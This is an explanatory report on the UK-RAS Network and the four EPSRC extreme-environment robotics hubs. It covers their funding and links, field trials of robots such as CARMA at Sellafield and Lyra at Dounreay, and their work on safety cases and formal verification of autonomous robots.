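# The UK-RAS Network and the EPSRC robotics hubs for extreme environments

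## The network, the four hubs and the documented links between them

Between 2017 and 2022 the UK government paid four university-led research consortia, called hubs, to develop robots for places where people cannot safely work. Robotics and Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear (RAIN) and the National Centre for Nuclear Robotics (NCNR) covered nuclear sites. Offshore Robotics for Certification of Assets (ORCA) covered wind farms and oil and gas platforms, and Future AI and Robotics for Space (FAIR-SPACE) covered satellites and planetary rovers. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds engineering and physical science in British universities, managed all four.

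EPSRC also funds the UK-RAS Network, which links the universities that work on robotics and autonomous systems (RAS). The network and the hubs have many universities and some people in common, and there is one named joint workshop between them. The programme's own accounts of the hubs mention no formal tie to the network, so the evidence suggests that the hubs are loosely connected to it rather than a branch of it.

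### The UK-RAS Network

The network predates the hubs. In 2012 the government named robotics and autonomous systems one of its "Eight Great Technologies" and put £25 million into equipment at eight university centres. According to *EPSRC UK-RAS Network*, a profile on the robotics news site Robohub, the network was founded in March 2015 to coordinate those eight centres and four EPSRC centres for doctoral training. It launched publicly at the Science Museum in London on 23 June 2015. Loughborough University's *Loughborough at the heart of new robotics network* (2015) names twelve founding members and the first chair, Guang-Zhong Yang of Imperial College London.

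The UK-RAS Network mostly brings people together, through conferences, roadmap meetings, a UK Robotics Week and public exhibitions. It also supports secondments between universities and companies, and advises government. It had 35 partner universities at the time of the Robohub profile.

### The programme and its budget

The hubs belonged to a larger programme, Robotics and AI in Extreme Environments, later renamed Robots for a Safer World. Its money came from the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, which the government had announced in November 2016 to turn research into industrial products. The UK government's *Robotics and AI* (2017), published on 8 November, gave the programme's budget as £93 million. The hubs were to get £44.5 million of this, and their commercial and international partners promised another £51.6 million. Innovate UK, the government's agency for business innovation,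 ran the other two strands, which were joint research projects led by companies and demonstrators that let companies test robots in real or realistic facilities.

In 2020, after the pandemic began, the government added a £15 million one-year extension and widened the scope to farming, logistics, construction and health care. The official evaluation, Technopolis and Ipsos MORI's *ISCF Robotics and Artificial Intelligence in Extreme Environments* (2023), gives a final figure of £112.4 million, of which the hubs received £49.3 million, or 44%.

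Estimates of industry's contribution differ widely. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body that now includes EPSRC, published a project directory, *Robots for a Safer World*, at the end of the programme. It reports "over £500 million of industry matched funding" alongside the government's money. UKRI's web page for the completed programme, also titled *Robots for a safer world*, gives the same figure. Technopolis and Ipsos MORI put the total from all outside sources at £87.5 million: £49.7 million in cash, £30.2 million in kind, and £7.6 million from other public bodies. Without the public money, that leaves £79.9 million, less than a sixth of UKRI's figure.

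The two totals probably measure different things. On its web page, UKRI describes the £500 million as funding "into our community", which could include money that participating companies raised outside the funded projects. UKRI gives no breakdown, so this is a guess. The evaluators' itemised total is the better guide to the size of the projects. However, their table, headed "total commitments", lists £51.7 million from the hubs' partners, almost exactly what partners had promised at the launch. It therefore seems to record pledges, which may differ from what the partners delivered.

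### What the hubs were for

The terms "autonomy" and "technology readiness level" (TRL) recur in the hubs' aims. Autonomy is a robot's ability to choose its actions from its own sensor readings, without an operator steering each movement. A robot can be partly autonomous. NCNR's entry in the UKRI directory stresses shared control, in which a person and an AI system steer together, because complex remote tasks are too hard for an operator alone and safety-critical sites require a human in the loop. TRL is a scale of maturity that runs from 1, when researchers have only observed the basic principle, to 9, when the finished system has been proven in operation. University research tends to be near the bottom of the scale, while buyers want products at the top.

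Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need in its real setting. A robot that surveys floors for radioactive contamination could cover every square metre its specification demands, and so pass verification, yet fail validation because the safety staff also need readings from behind the pipework. Assurance is the argument and evidence that justify confidence in a system's safety, and some of that support comes from verification and validation.

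The table below lists the four hubs. Their leaders, founding members, purposes and first grants come from *Funding for £84 million for artificial intelligence and robotics research*, a UK government press release from the day of the launch. The last column gives the grant awards that UKRI listed when the programme was closing.

| Hub | Lead university and first leader | Other founding members | Purpose | Grant, 2017 | Grant in final directory |
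|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCNR | Birmingham (Rustam Stolkin) | Bristol, Edinburgh, Essex, Lancaster, Lincoln, Queen Mary University of London, West of England | Handling nuclear waste; monitoring existing power stations; building and running new ones | £11.3m | £12.26m |
| RAIN | Manchester (Barry Lennox) | Bristol, Lancaster, Liverpool, Nottingham, Oxford, Sheffield; the UK Atomic Energy Authority's RACE centre | Decommissioning and waste; fusion; longer plant life; new power stations | £11.9m | £14.78m |
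| ORCA | Heriot-Watt (David Lane) | Edinburgh, Imperial College London, Liverpool, Oxford | Inspecting and maintaining offshore structures from the air, on deck and under water | £14.3m | £16.80m |
| FAIR-SPACE | Surrey (Yang Gao) | Edinburgh, Imperial College London, Liverpool, Salford, Warwick | Space robots that can do complex tasks on long missions with little help from the ground | £6.7m | £8.60m |

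RAIN and ORCA both won extension money, which helps explain why their grants grew. Sources give different figures for FAIR-SPACE's grant. Technopolis and Ipsos MORI put it at £7.95 million, while the hub's own directory entry gives both £6.9 million for the initial three years and the £8.6 million award. The UK Space Agency paid part of the grant and the hub continued until March 2021, so the figures may cover different funders and periods.

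Accounts of NCNR often give its budget as £42 million, more than three times its grant. Technopolis and Ipsos MORI took a similar estimate, £41 million over three years, from the hub's grant application. This consisted of £12.3 million from the programme, with the rest to come from the participating research institutes and private investors. One of the hub's partners, the venture capital firm Shield Investment Management, had also set aside £10 million for companies spun out of the research, but the evaluators do not say whether the estimate includes it. Their case study of NCNR contains at least one error, a report of a damaged fuel element and a restart at a research reactor in Maryland, which belongs to an unrelated American centre with the same initials. The grant figure is still reliable, because it matches the directory's.

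The two nuclear hubs have almost entirely overlapping stated purposes, and the one clear difference is that RAIN also covers fusion. Technopolis and Ipsos MORI declined to judge whether the programme should have chosen both, but they say it "may have played a role" that the funders selected proposals on quality, by their standard procedure, and had to allocate the money fast. British universities were already strong in nuclear robotics, so two good nuclear bids were likely. On that reading, both hubs were chosen through competition, and nobody had planned a division of labour between them. The choice shaped the programme, with nuclear work receiving 40% of total investment (£80.7 million) across only 16 of the 149 projects.

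### Links between the hubs

The best-documented connection is shared membership. In the 2017 lists, 18 universities filled 26 places. No university was a founding member of all four hubs. Edinburgh was in every hub except RAIN, and Liverpool was in every hub except NCNR. Bristol and Lancaster were in both nuclear hubs, Oxford was in RAIN and ORCA, and Imperial was in ORCA and FAIR-SPACE. Every pair of hubs had at least one founding university in common, but Edinburgh was the only one that NCNR shared with ORCA or FAIR-SPACE.

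The overlap between the hubs grew as more institutions joined. Lancaster joined ORCA, its third hub, in January 2020, along with seven other institutions. Leeds joined both nuclear hubs after the original bids. UKRI's directory also lists Manchester, which led RAIN, as a collaborator in FAIR-SPACE, the only case of one hub's lead university taking part in another. The later membership lists are less reliable than the founding ones. RAIN's directory entry runs two versions of its list together, and the second has Warwick in place of Liverpool and Sheffield.

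Hubs that share a university do not necessarily share work, since a large university may have several robotics groups that seldom meet. Oxford is the clearest case of overlap. Oxford Robotics Institute's *Robots for a Safer World* describes a £725,000 award to continue in both ORCA and RAIN and to start a third project with a company, with one team under Nick Hawes, Ioannis Havoutis and Maurice Fallon covering all three. For ORCA, the institute worked on four-legged robots that inspect and handle equipment, and for RAIN it worked on control methods that keep such robots steady on rough, unknown ground. Work on one project probably informed the other, although the institute does not identify a specific result that did.

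The two nuclear hubs, RAIN and NCNR, competed for the same money in 2017 and also had partly the same background. Manchester had led an earlier £4.6 million EPSRC programme, Robotics for Nuclear Environments. Technopolis and Ipsos MORI describe RAIN as closely aligned with that programme. Their case study of NCNR cites the same grant among the projects that had built relations between NCNR's research groups, the National Nuclear Laboratory and Sellafield, the largest British nuclear site.

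There is much less evidence of the hubs themselves working together. ORCA reported in the UKRI directory that "cross-hub interaction has continued throughout", but gave only one example, a workshop on digital twins at ICRA 2021, a leading international robotics conference, and did not list the hubs that took part. (A digital twin is a computer model of a physical system that is kept up to date with live data.) Technopolis and Ipsos MORI place FAIR-SPACE at the same conference and mention in general terms that it engaged with the other hubs. This is consistent with ORCA's account but does not establish which hubs took part in the workshop. Neither the four case studies in the evaluation nor the four directory entries describe a research project that two hubs ran jointly.

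Technology could also cross between sectors by other routes. For instance, a gripper from FAIR-SPACE was used in a nuclear decommissioning project, but a company led that project under the Innovate UK part of the programme, and neither nuclear hub appears among its partners. Such exchanges were supposed to be common, but the evaluators found that all the strands had started at once and committed most of their money in the first year, which left little room to coordinate them afterwards.

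### Ties to the UK-RAS Network

The most direct evidence linking the network to the hubs is a single sentence by Technopolis and Ipsos MORI, who write that RAIN's investigators were "closely involved in national networks" and name the UK-RAS Network as one, alongside an Innovate UK interest group on the same subject. They do not identify the investigators or their roles. The case studies of the other three hubs do not mention the network, and neither do any of the hubs' directory entries.

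Yang Gao of Surrey was the lead author of a white paper on space robotics that the network published in July 2016 (*New white paper showcases the future of space robotics*, 2016). Sixteen months later she was leading FAIR-SPACE. The network had therefore turned to her as an authority on space robots before the hub existed. Her role is weaker evidence of a link in the hub's later years, because Martin Sweeting became director in July 2019.

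The network and the hubs had many members in common. Seven of the network's twelve founding members were also founding members of hubs: Edinburgh, Heriot-Watt, Imperial, Liverpool, Oxford, Sheffield and Warwick. An eighth, Bristol Robotics Laboratory, is a joint venture of two NCNR universities. Leeds, Southampton and University College London each joined a hub later, so Loughborough is the only founding member outside the hubs. IoT Insider describes Robert Richardson, a professor at Leeds, as a former executive chair of the network. RACE, the Atomic Energy Authority's robotics centre, was both a founding partner of RAIN and a supporter of the network. Much of this overlap was bound to happen in a small field, because a network that aims to include the country's main robotics departments will share members with any large robotics grant. Three of the four hub leads (Birmingham, Manchester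 and Surrey) were not among the network's founders.

The network claims that its public engagement and support to policymakers "have led to significant investment" by funding agencies, and gives Robots for a Safer World as the first example. The claim appears in the grant description for its phase from October 2023 to September 2026, which the University of Manchester published. It is consistent with the dates, since the network was two years old when ministers announced the programme. But the network was describing its own record to a funder as an applicant, and it does not specify which advice reached which official. The evaluators trace the programme to the government's industrial strategy and do not credit the network.

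The hubs were at least intended to connect with the network. In 2018, Technopolis and Ipsos MORI drew up a logic model for the programme, a chart of what each strand should do and what should follow. The first task it lists for the hubs is to "provide a leadership role in national networks", but it does not specify the UK-RAS Network or set a measure of success. The clearest example of such leadership in the directory is NCNR's international work. NCNR helped to create a group on robotics for harsh environments within euRobotics, the European robotics association, and another group, chaired by Stolkin, on remote systems at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency.

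## Field trials at nuclear, offshore and space test sites

The hubs tested their robots at sites ranging from contaminated buildings at Sellafield to a ground rig that simulates work in orbit. RAIN's trials have the fullest public record. Its most autonomous robot worked on floors where the contamination was already known, while a person with a joypad drove the robot that entered an uncharted duct.

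### CARMA at Sellafield

Nuclear sites employ health physics surveyors, who check floors for radioactive contamination by moving a handheld probe slowly over them at a fixed height. The work is repetitive. *CARMA II* (Nouri Rahmat Abadi, West and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that half of these surveyors will retire within 10 to 15 years. The Continuous Autonomous Radiation Monitoring Assistance robot (CARMA) would take over routine floor surveys. It mainly checks for alpha contamination. Alpha particles travel only a few centimetres in air, so the detector has to pass just above the floor.

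Work on CARMA began in 2016, before RAIN existed, with a postdoctoral award from the University of Manchester, Sellafield and the National Nuclear Laboratory. The first version used a Turtlebot 2, a small commercial robot base, and *CARMA Nuclear Inspection Robot* (Griffiths, Martin and colleagues, 2018) called it "semi-autonomous". CARMA had reached TRL 3 or 4 by the time RAIN took over its development.

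CARMA then ran twice in working areas of Sellafield's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP). Both areas contained alpha contamination that staff knew about and that posed no hazard. The runs tested whether the robot could find the source by itself and map the room with its radiation readings. Technopolis and Ipsos MORI call both deployments successful, but they do not report the area covered, the number of passes or whether the robot missed anything.

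It is unclear which version of the robot did this. Nouri Rahmat Abadi and colleagues credit an early prototype of its successor, CARMA II, with the "first ever autonomous radiometric survey on the Sellafield site". That prototype marked a known alpha source in the correct place on its map. They mention neither THORP nor a second deployment, so their survey could be one of the evaluators' two trials or a separate one. The version matters because the first CARMA could not detect alpha contamination until it had driven over it, and its wheels could then carry the contamination onto clean floor.

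An operator can first drive CARMA II around with a joystick to map the room, and then drags markers on a screen to outline the area to survey. Software fills the outline with concentric loops, and the robot follows them from the innermost outwards, choosing its own way around obstacles. If the alpha or beta reading from the detector at its front passes a threshold the operator has set, the robot reverses one metre, marks the patch as something to avoid and plans a route around it. It skips points it cannot reach and returns to its starting place when the battery runs low.

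The detector also limits the robot's speed. If *d* is the distance from the detector to the wheels and *t* is the time between readings, the speed must stay below *d*/*t*, or the wheels could reach a patch before the reading arrives. With a distance of about 0.25 metres and one reading per second, the limit is about 0.25 metres per second. The team kept CARMA II to 0.2 metres per second, a fifth of its top speed.

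The researchers tested the avoidance system with simulated radiation sources, without giving the robot their positions. CARMA II backed away from the mock alpha patch and continued its survey without crossing the patch. In a separate test, avoiding a mock gamma source reduced the robot's total gamma exposure by 13% but left some gaps in the survey. The paper shows the paths from individual runs but gives no success rate.

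### What became of CARMA

Technopolis and Ipsos MORI report that CARMA rose from TRL 4 to TRL 7 in less than two years under RAIN. TRL 7 means that a prototype has worked in the kind of setting it is meant for, which fits the Sellafield trials. It does not mean that a site has adopted the robot or that anyone sells it.

Nuvia, a nuclear engineering company, was supposed to bring CARMA to market through a two-year project that Innovate UK partly funded. The evaluation gives conflicting accounts of what happened:

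- In a case study in the main text, the evaluators write that Nuvia is "now" commercialising the robot. A few lines later they write that CARMA was "not deployed due to commercial conflicts".
- Their summary of the hubs' progress lists CARMA as deployed in an active area at Sellafield.
- In an appendix, they describe the two THORP deployments and report that Nuvia expected a finished product by the third quarter of 2020, with multi-million-pound sales in Britain and abroad. They also write that disagreements about priorities kept the first CARMA off the market, and that Nuvia was testing CARMA 2 and CARMA 3.0. Elsewhere in the same appendix, the hub's researchers are the ones developing CARMA 2.

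Much of the contradiction disappears if "deployed" sometimes means a trial and sometimes routine use. The evaluators also studied the programme in several rounds between 2018 and 2023, so some sentences are probably left over from earlier drafts. Most likely, CARMA completed its trials at Sellafield and Nuvia never sold the first version.

Later accounts of CARMA II do not mention Nuvia. BEC Business Cluster's *Robot's mission to detect radioactive contamination is success* instead names Ice Nine Robotics as the company preparing it for market. The University of Manchester developed the robot with the Robotics and AI Collaboration (RAICo), a partnership that grew out of RAIN's work with Sellafield. By the time of the article, CARMA II had surveyed two drum stores at Sellafield, one with low radioactivity and one with high. Staff had already surveyed both, so the team could compare the robot's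 readings with theirs, but the article does not include the comparison.

Enlit, an energy news outlet, reported the same news in February 2025, about nine years after the project began, when Ice Nine was still making "tweaks" before a possible roll-out. Sellafield has continued to test robots for other routine checks. *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield*, from February 2026, describes a RAICo tool that wipes surfaces to test for contamination, a task staff do by hand hundreds of times a day.

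### Vega and Lyra at Dounreay

RAIN also worked at Dounreay, a former nuclear research site on the north coast of Scotland. Its first robot there was Vega, a tracked vehicle that weighed 5.5 kilograms and cost about £1,500 in parts. In the paper *Vega*, Bird, Nancekievill and colleagues (2021) wanted a robot cheap enough to abandon. To test decontamination, they drove it through a fluorescent powder that stood in for radioactive dust, then cleaned it twice. Powder remained on the body and tracks, and inside the robot, so they concluded that a site would have to discard Vega after such a job or keep it in the contaminated building for reuse.

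Vega surveyed a radioactive waste store at Dounreay. It also ran in non-radioactive tests for the Atomic Weapons Establishment, where its map was accurate to within 5 centimetres over a 150-metre route. A person drove it every time. The team included software for autonomous exploration only for demonstrations, because the industry preferred remote control for the time being.

The researchers also exposed Vega's electronic parts to gamma radiation until they failed. The weakest part, a drive motor, stopped after absorbing 82.6 gray of radiation. At 2 gray per hour, the level of a hot spot inside a pressurised water reactor, the motor would last about 41 hours. The researchers tested parts from only one robot, so the result gives little idea of how much other Vegas would vary.

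Technopolis and Ipsos MORI credit the robot Vega with surveying a radioactive drain at Dounreay in 2021 and 2022, but the second year is probably wrong. According to *Robot goes underground at Dounreay* (2022), a government news story, the first robot had trials in an inactive building in 2020 and made a limited survey of the laboratories in 2021. A new robot, Lyra, then surveyed a 140-metre ventilation duct in February 2022. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for cleaning up Dounreay, identifies the first robot as Vega and Lyra as its successor in *Robots helping to solve decommissioning challenges*. It says the early trials "encountered a range of technical difficulties" but does not list them.

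The duct ran under the laboratories' central corridor, and its size and radioactivity kept people out. An operator drove Lyra with a joypad and moved a second arm, whose movements Lyra's arm copied. Lyra carried five radiation detectors, a laser scanner and two cameras, according to the University of Manchester's *A robot called Lyra is helping transform nuclear infrastructure inspection*. The survey produced a 3D video overlaid with radiation readings, which let staff locate each hot spot. The arm also took swabs for laboratory analysis. Dounreay's project manager said the results would help the site decide how to decommission the duct.

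The team had also fitted a winch to drag Lyra out if it got stuck on rubble, and a remote switch to restart it. The accounts do not mention whether anyone had to use either. This would be useful to know because a robot can produce a complete map even if it needs rescuing during the survey.

### NCNR's drones and cutting planner

As part of NCNR's work on aerial radiation mapping, Tom Scott's team at the University of Bristol flew autonomous drone surveys at Chernobyl, Fukushima and the Pridniprovskiy Chemical Plant, a heavily contaminated uranium processing site in Ukraine. Technopolis and Ipsos MORI report that such maps help organisations plan a clean-up by showing where the hazards are. They do not give the dates, the areas covered or the number of flights, or explain which decisions were automated. An "autonomous" survey drone may only follow a route that a person drew beforehand, which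 requires much less of the software than choosing where to fly next.

The hub's cutting work deals with a harder problem. Old nuclear plants contain pipes, vessels and steelwork that somebody has to cut up, often without accurate drawings. Remote cutting by hand is slow and demanding. The University of Birmingham therefore wrote software that plans the path of a cutting tool, such as a laser, across a surface that the robot has never seen before. The evaluators cite a 2019 paper on the method by Pardi, Ortenzi and colleagues. The planning works roughly like this:

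1. A depth camera scans the object and produces a point cloud, a set of points in space that lie on its visible surface. The robot needs no prior model of the object.
2. The planner receives a start point and an end point for the cut.
3. It samples points on the surface and links them into many possible paths between the two ends.
4. It scores each path on its length and on the arm's "manipulability", meaning how easily the arm can move the tool in any direction from its current pose.
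5. It picks a path that does well on both, and the arm moves the tool along it.

A standard measure of manipulability is √det(*JJ*ᵀ), where *J* is the matrix that converts the speeds of the arm's joints into the speed of the tool. The measure falls to zero when the arm reaches a pose, such as full stretch, from which it cannot move the tool in at least one direction. An arm that reaches such a pose halfway through a cut may have to stop. A cut that only has to break up scrap does not have to be straight, so the planner can route it around these poses.

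The Birmingham team demonstrated the software on a test rig at the National Nuclear Laboratory. NCNR then began adapting it for a mobile cutting robot at Bristol Robotics Laboratory; the robot had run in test environments. The evaluators list autonomous handling "inside live radioactive environments" at TRL 7 as a separate achievement, so that rating does not apply to the mobile cutting robot.

### ORCA's chat interface

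The offshore trial that the evaluators describe in most detail tested MIRIAM, ORCA's chatbot that tells operators what an underwater vehicle is doing and what state it is in. Operators cannot see the vehicle and may not know why it has changed course, which can lead them to abort a mission that was going well. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory provided the initial funding for MIRIAM. The chatbot helps the person supervising the vehicle but does not itself make the vehicle more autonomous.

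ORCA showed MIRIAM at demonstration events in 2018 and 2019. The oil and gas company Total saw a use for it and set up a joint project with the hub in late 2019. The work contributed to JARVIS, Total's project on communication between people and robots. Total then launched a pilot at its gas plants in Shetland on 21 January, probably in 2020, and an ORCA researcher travelled there to help.

Technopolis and Ipsos MORI write only that the pilot "features contributions" from ORCA, so operators there may not have used MIRIAM itself. They published in 2023 but still discuss the pilot's success as something in the future. They do not report whether operators with the chatbot aborted fewer missions or noticed faults sooner. ORCA's industry partners completed more than ten field trials in all, but the evaluators do not describe them individually.

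### FAIR-SPACE's satellite-grasping demonstrator

FAIR-SPACE tested its robots on the ground. It built a demonstrator that simulates handling objects in orbit for three possible jobs: servicing satellites, assembling telescopes and removing debris. The demonstrator can imitate cooperative targets and uncooperative ones, such as a dead satellite that cannot hold itself steady.

Shadow Robot Company, which makes humanlike robot hands, used the demonstrator to try grasping a satellite by its engine nozzle. The nozzle is a sensible place to grip because both working and dead satellites have one, whereas few old satellites have a handle for a robot. Nikos Mavrakis at the University of Surrey wrote the software, which worked out the grasp autonomously from camera images. The evaluators report that the company demonstrated this successfully, but do not say how many grasps it attempted or how many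 failed.

The trial also leaves out much of what makes the job difficult in space. Nothing holds a satellite in place in orbit, so a slightly mistimed touch can push it away or set it spinning. A ground rig can reproduce some of this motion, but the evaluators do not explain how closely this one did.

### How far the CARMA trials go

Most of these accounts are case reports, in which the people who built or paid for a robot describe what it did on a few occasions. They are good evidence that a task is feasible. For example, CARMA's team showed that a robot could survey a floor at Sellafield and correctly map an alpha source. The contamination was already known, so staff could check the robot's result.

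The trials provide very little evidence of how often CARMA would fail. If every survey has the same chance of failure, *p*, and one survey does not affect the next, the chance of two successes in a row is (1 − *p*)², which falls below 5% only when *p* exceeds about 78%. At the usual 95% confidence level, two successful deployments therefore rule out only failure rates above about 78%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take 299 surveys without a failure, and showing that a robot is safe can take far more testing.

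Even 299 perfect surveys in the same two rooms would not show how well CARMA works elsewhere, such as on a wet floor or among loose radioactive dust. The avoidance tests used simulated sources, so they showed that CARMA II could steer around a patch, but not that its wheels would stay clean near real contamination. The drum stores were a harder test, and Sellafield had its own surveys of them to check against. Publishing how often the robot and the human surveyors disagreed would be the simplest way to start estimating CARMA's error rate.

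## How the hubs approached the safety of autonomous robots

Field trials alone can rarely show that a robot's failure rate is low, so the hubs also looked for other kinds of evidence. RAIN worked on safety arguments and mathematical proofs, and talked to the nuclear regulator. ORCA wanted robots that could help demonstrate their own safety, FAIR-SPACE had a research theme on reliable software, and NCNR kept a person in control. RAIN's work is the best documented, but its main safety case was for a hypothetical robot, and the most detailed proofs the hubs funded were for a rover in a simulated building.

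### The uncertainty loop

Technopolis and Ipsos MORI describe an "uncertainty loop" that holds autonomous robots back. Developers need data from real use to show that a robot is safe, but regulators restrict its use until they know how safe it is. The evaluators expect robots to get stuck in this loop at TRL 8 or 9, just above the level that CARMA reached.

To work out how much test data a developer would need, suppose a robot has dangerous failures at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without one is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a robot with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−*rT*) to 0.05 gives *T* = ln 20 / *r*, or about 3/*r* hours.

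For a limit of one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, the test therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free hours. One robot would have to run day and night for almost three and a half years, and ten identical robots for about four months. If the testers see one failure, the total rises to about 47,000 hours.

The evaluators take the idea from Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study of self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers.

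The calculation depends on three assumptions that research robots seldom meet:

- **The failure rate is constant.** In practice, new machines have early faults and old ones wear out.
- **The test conditions represent the real ones.** Hours in a clean corridor are poor evidence about a duct full of rubble.
- **The software does not change.** After an update, the earlier hours count only if the developers can show that the change did not affect safety.

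### RAIN's safety case for a pond robot

RAIN had five working groups, one of them on autonomy and verification. UKRI says this group built connections with the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear safety regulator, on the use of robotics and AI in the industry. Technopolis and Ipsos MORI add that RAIN was working with ONR and Culham, the centre of British fusion research, on how to regulate nuclear robots in future. Neither identifies a rule or decision that changed as a result.

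The most concrete product of this contact is a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that an activity is safe enough. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) describes one for a robot boat that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. RAIN funded the work, and ONR and Sellafield commented on it, though their comments do not amount to approval. The robot was hypothetical because no suitable deployment was available in time, and the safety case has placeholders where a real one would need documents.

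A safety case of this kind starts with the hazards of a particular robot doing a particular job in one place. The developers then compare ways to make each risk "as low as reasonably practicable", the standard British law requires. Anderson and Dennis focused on the risk that the boat would hit the pond wall or something in the water. They estimated that a collision would result in a radiation dose of less than 2 millisieverts, which is below what an average person in Britain receives in a year. They proposed two ways to prevent a collision.

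The simpler one is a guard that works independently of the robot's software. Flexible whiskers surround the boat, and when one touches something it presses a switch that cuts power to the propellers. The guard can only stop the boat, while a more intelligent system could steer around the obstacle. But it is so simple that engineers can predict its behaviour and estimate how often it will fail. Anderson and Dennis were "reasonably certain" that a site could use this method already.

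The other method makes the robot's own decisions part of the safety system. A machine-learning image classifier looks for obstacles, and so does a separate sensor, such as sonar or a laser scanner. If either detects one, a program made of explicit rules chooses how to avoid it. Anderson and Dennis thought it infeasible to make any safety claim for the classifier, so the claim rests on the other sensor and the rules. The rules can be verified by mathematical proof, but the tools for this were academic software, not mature enough for a nuclear site. Anderson and Dennis expected the method to become feasible in the medium term.

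The guard lets developers avoid much of the uncertainty loop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the boat bumps into something once every 10 hours and the whiskers fail to cut the power on one contact in 1,000. If the two are independent, the guard will fail to stop a collision about once every 10,000 hours. Showing this directly would take 30,000 hours in the pond. Showing that the switch fails less than once in 1,000 presses takes about 3,000 presses without a failure, which a test bench could do in a little over eight hours at one press every ten seconds. The developers would still need to measure how often the boat bumps into things and check that the switch works as well in the pond as on the bench.

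This approach works only where a simple device can make the robot safe. Cutting the power is a reasonable response to a collision in a pond, but it would be a poor one in intense radiation because the robot needs to leave.

### A worked example: when to turn back

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) verified an inspection rover in a simulated nuclear waste store, which must turn back when the radiation it measures passes a limit. RAIN, ORCA and FAIR-SPACE all helped fund the research, which began in 2018 at the University of Liverpool, a member of all three hubs. It is the clearest documented case of research across the hubs, although the researchers were all at Liverpool when it began.

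The rover takes a reading at each of 12 points. Its software labels a reading green below 120 on the simulation's scale, orange from 120 up to 250, and red at 250 or above. After an orange or red reading, the rover should abandon the inspection and head for the door.

The researchers divided the software into four parts and wrote a contract for each, setting out what the part may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. They then checked each part with a method suited to it. The last column of the table gives examples of what would still need testing on a real robot.

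| Part | How the researchers checked it | Left for sensor tests and site trials |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation sensor software | Proof by hand that it gives every reading the right label | Whether the reading itself is right |
| Decision-making program | Automated check of every state the program could reach in the scenario | Whether the robot reacts in time and reaches the door |
| Navigation | 47 simulated journeys | Wheel slip, rubble and unexpected obstacles |
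| Position estimate | Reading through the code | Accuracy with noisy sensors |

The check on the decision-making program is called model checking. A tool examines every state the program can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. Here the rule was □(danger → ◇ heading for the door), which means that whenever the program registers a dangerous reading, it must eventually decide to head for the door. The program passed. Ordinary testing could not have shown that it always follows this rule, because testers only see the cases they try.

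The proof is only about the program's decisions, and the robot could still fail in several ways:

- **The detector gives a false reading.** If it sticks at zero, the software will correctly label zero as green, every proof will still hold, and the robot will drive on into the radiation. Some Geiger counters also read low in very intense fields. Testers would need to expose the detector to known sources, including ones well above the limit.
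- **The robot reacts too late.** "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the rule allows a delay of a second or an hour.
- **The robot cannot get back.** The proof ends when the program decides to go to the door. If a movement then fails, the program records the failure and does nothing more. The researchers also assumed that the battery would last.
- **The limit is wrong.** The proof applies to whatever number the designers chose. Whether 120 is low enough to protect the robot is a matter for validation.

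A proof can also establish the wrong property. Another rule was that the rover should inspect each point it reaches. The researchers noticed that their first formula allowed a program to skip point 4, because inspecting point 5 would satisfy it. They added a version that required the program to record each inspection.

The navigation results are weaker than the researchers' conclusion suggests. The rover stopped 21.4 centimetres from its target on average, which they judged acceptable because it was within their tolerance of 25 centimetres. However, at least one run exceeded that tolerance, ending 43 centimetres away. They also report a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, which is impossible with that average and a range from 8 to 43 centimetres. The standard deviation must have been at least 3.7 centimetres, so they probably meant 4 centimetres.

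### From simulation to a real robot

Researchers at Manchester, including one who had co-written the pond safety case, later tried a similar method on a physical robot. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) gave a small four-wheeled inspection robot a separate safety program whose only rule was to stop when an obstacle came within 5 centimetres. They applied model checking to the rule. They also used a simplified model of the code connecting the safety program to the navigation software to prove that a stop command would override the navigation software.

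In the laboratory, researchers moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and the robot stopped every time. In simulation, the safety program had to step in repeatedly, even after they adjusted the navigation software to keep further from obstacles, which suggests that the extra layer was useful.

The proof again leaves out timing. At 0.2 metres per second, the speed of CARMA II's surveys, a robot covers 5 centimetres in a quarter of a second, so a stop that comes "eventually" could easily come too late. The program also records that the robot has stopped as soon as it sends the command, whether or not the wheels have stopped. Because the safety program and the navigation software shared a laser scanner and a computer, one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept and intend to separate the two in a final version. The whisker guard in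 the pond safety case is already independent in this way.

### ORCA's self-certification

ORCA made self-certification one of its four original research strands. The aim was for a robot to help show that it is operating safely, even if its software learns, partly by predicting and diagnosing its own faults. The hub pursued this because offshore operators have to certify that their structures are sound and robots are difficult to assure, a difficulty that Technopolis and Ipsos MORI identify as a major obstacle to using them for that work. They add that existing regulations did not deal effectively with the technology.

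The name can mislead, because someone else must still judge the evidence a robot supplies about itself. UKRI's directory reports "significant technical advances" in this area, but neither it nor the evaluators report a certifier accepting such evidence.

One mechanism from research co-funded by ORCA, RAIN and FAIR-SPACE could contribute to self-certification, although the researchers do not use that term. Luckcuck and colleagues wrote a tool that turns each contract into a monitor, a small program that checks the robot's internal messages and reports an error when a part breaks its guarantee. On average over 30 runs, the monitors added almost no time to the simulated inspection.

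A monitor of this kind would record how the software behaved in real use, which is the evidence missing from the uncertainty loop. It would not catch the stuck detector, because the monitors check what each part guarantees but not its assumptions about the outside world. A false reading with the correct label would pass. The researchers propose to monitor those assumptions in future, though a second, independent detector would be the more obvious remedy.

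### FAIR-SPACE's systems engineering

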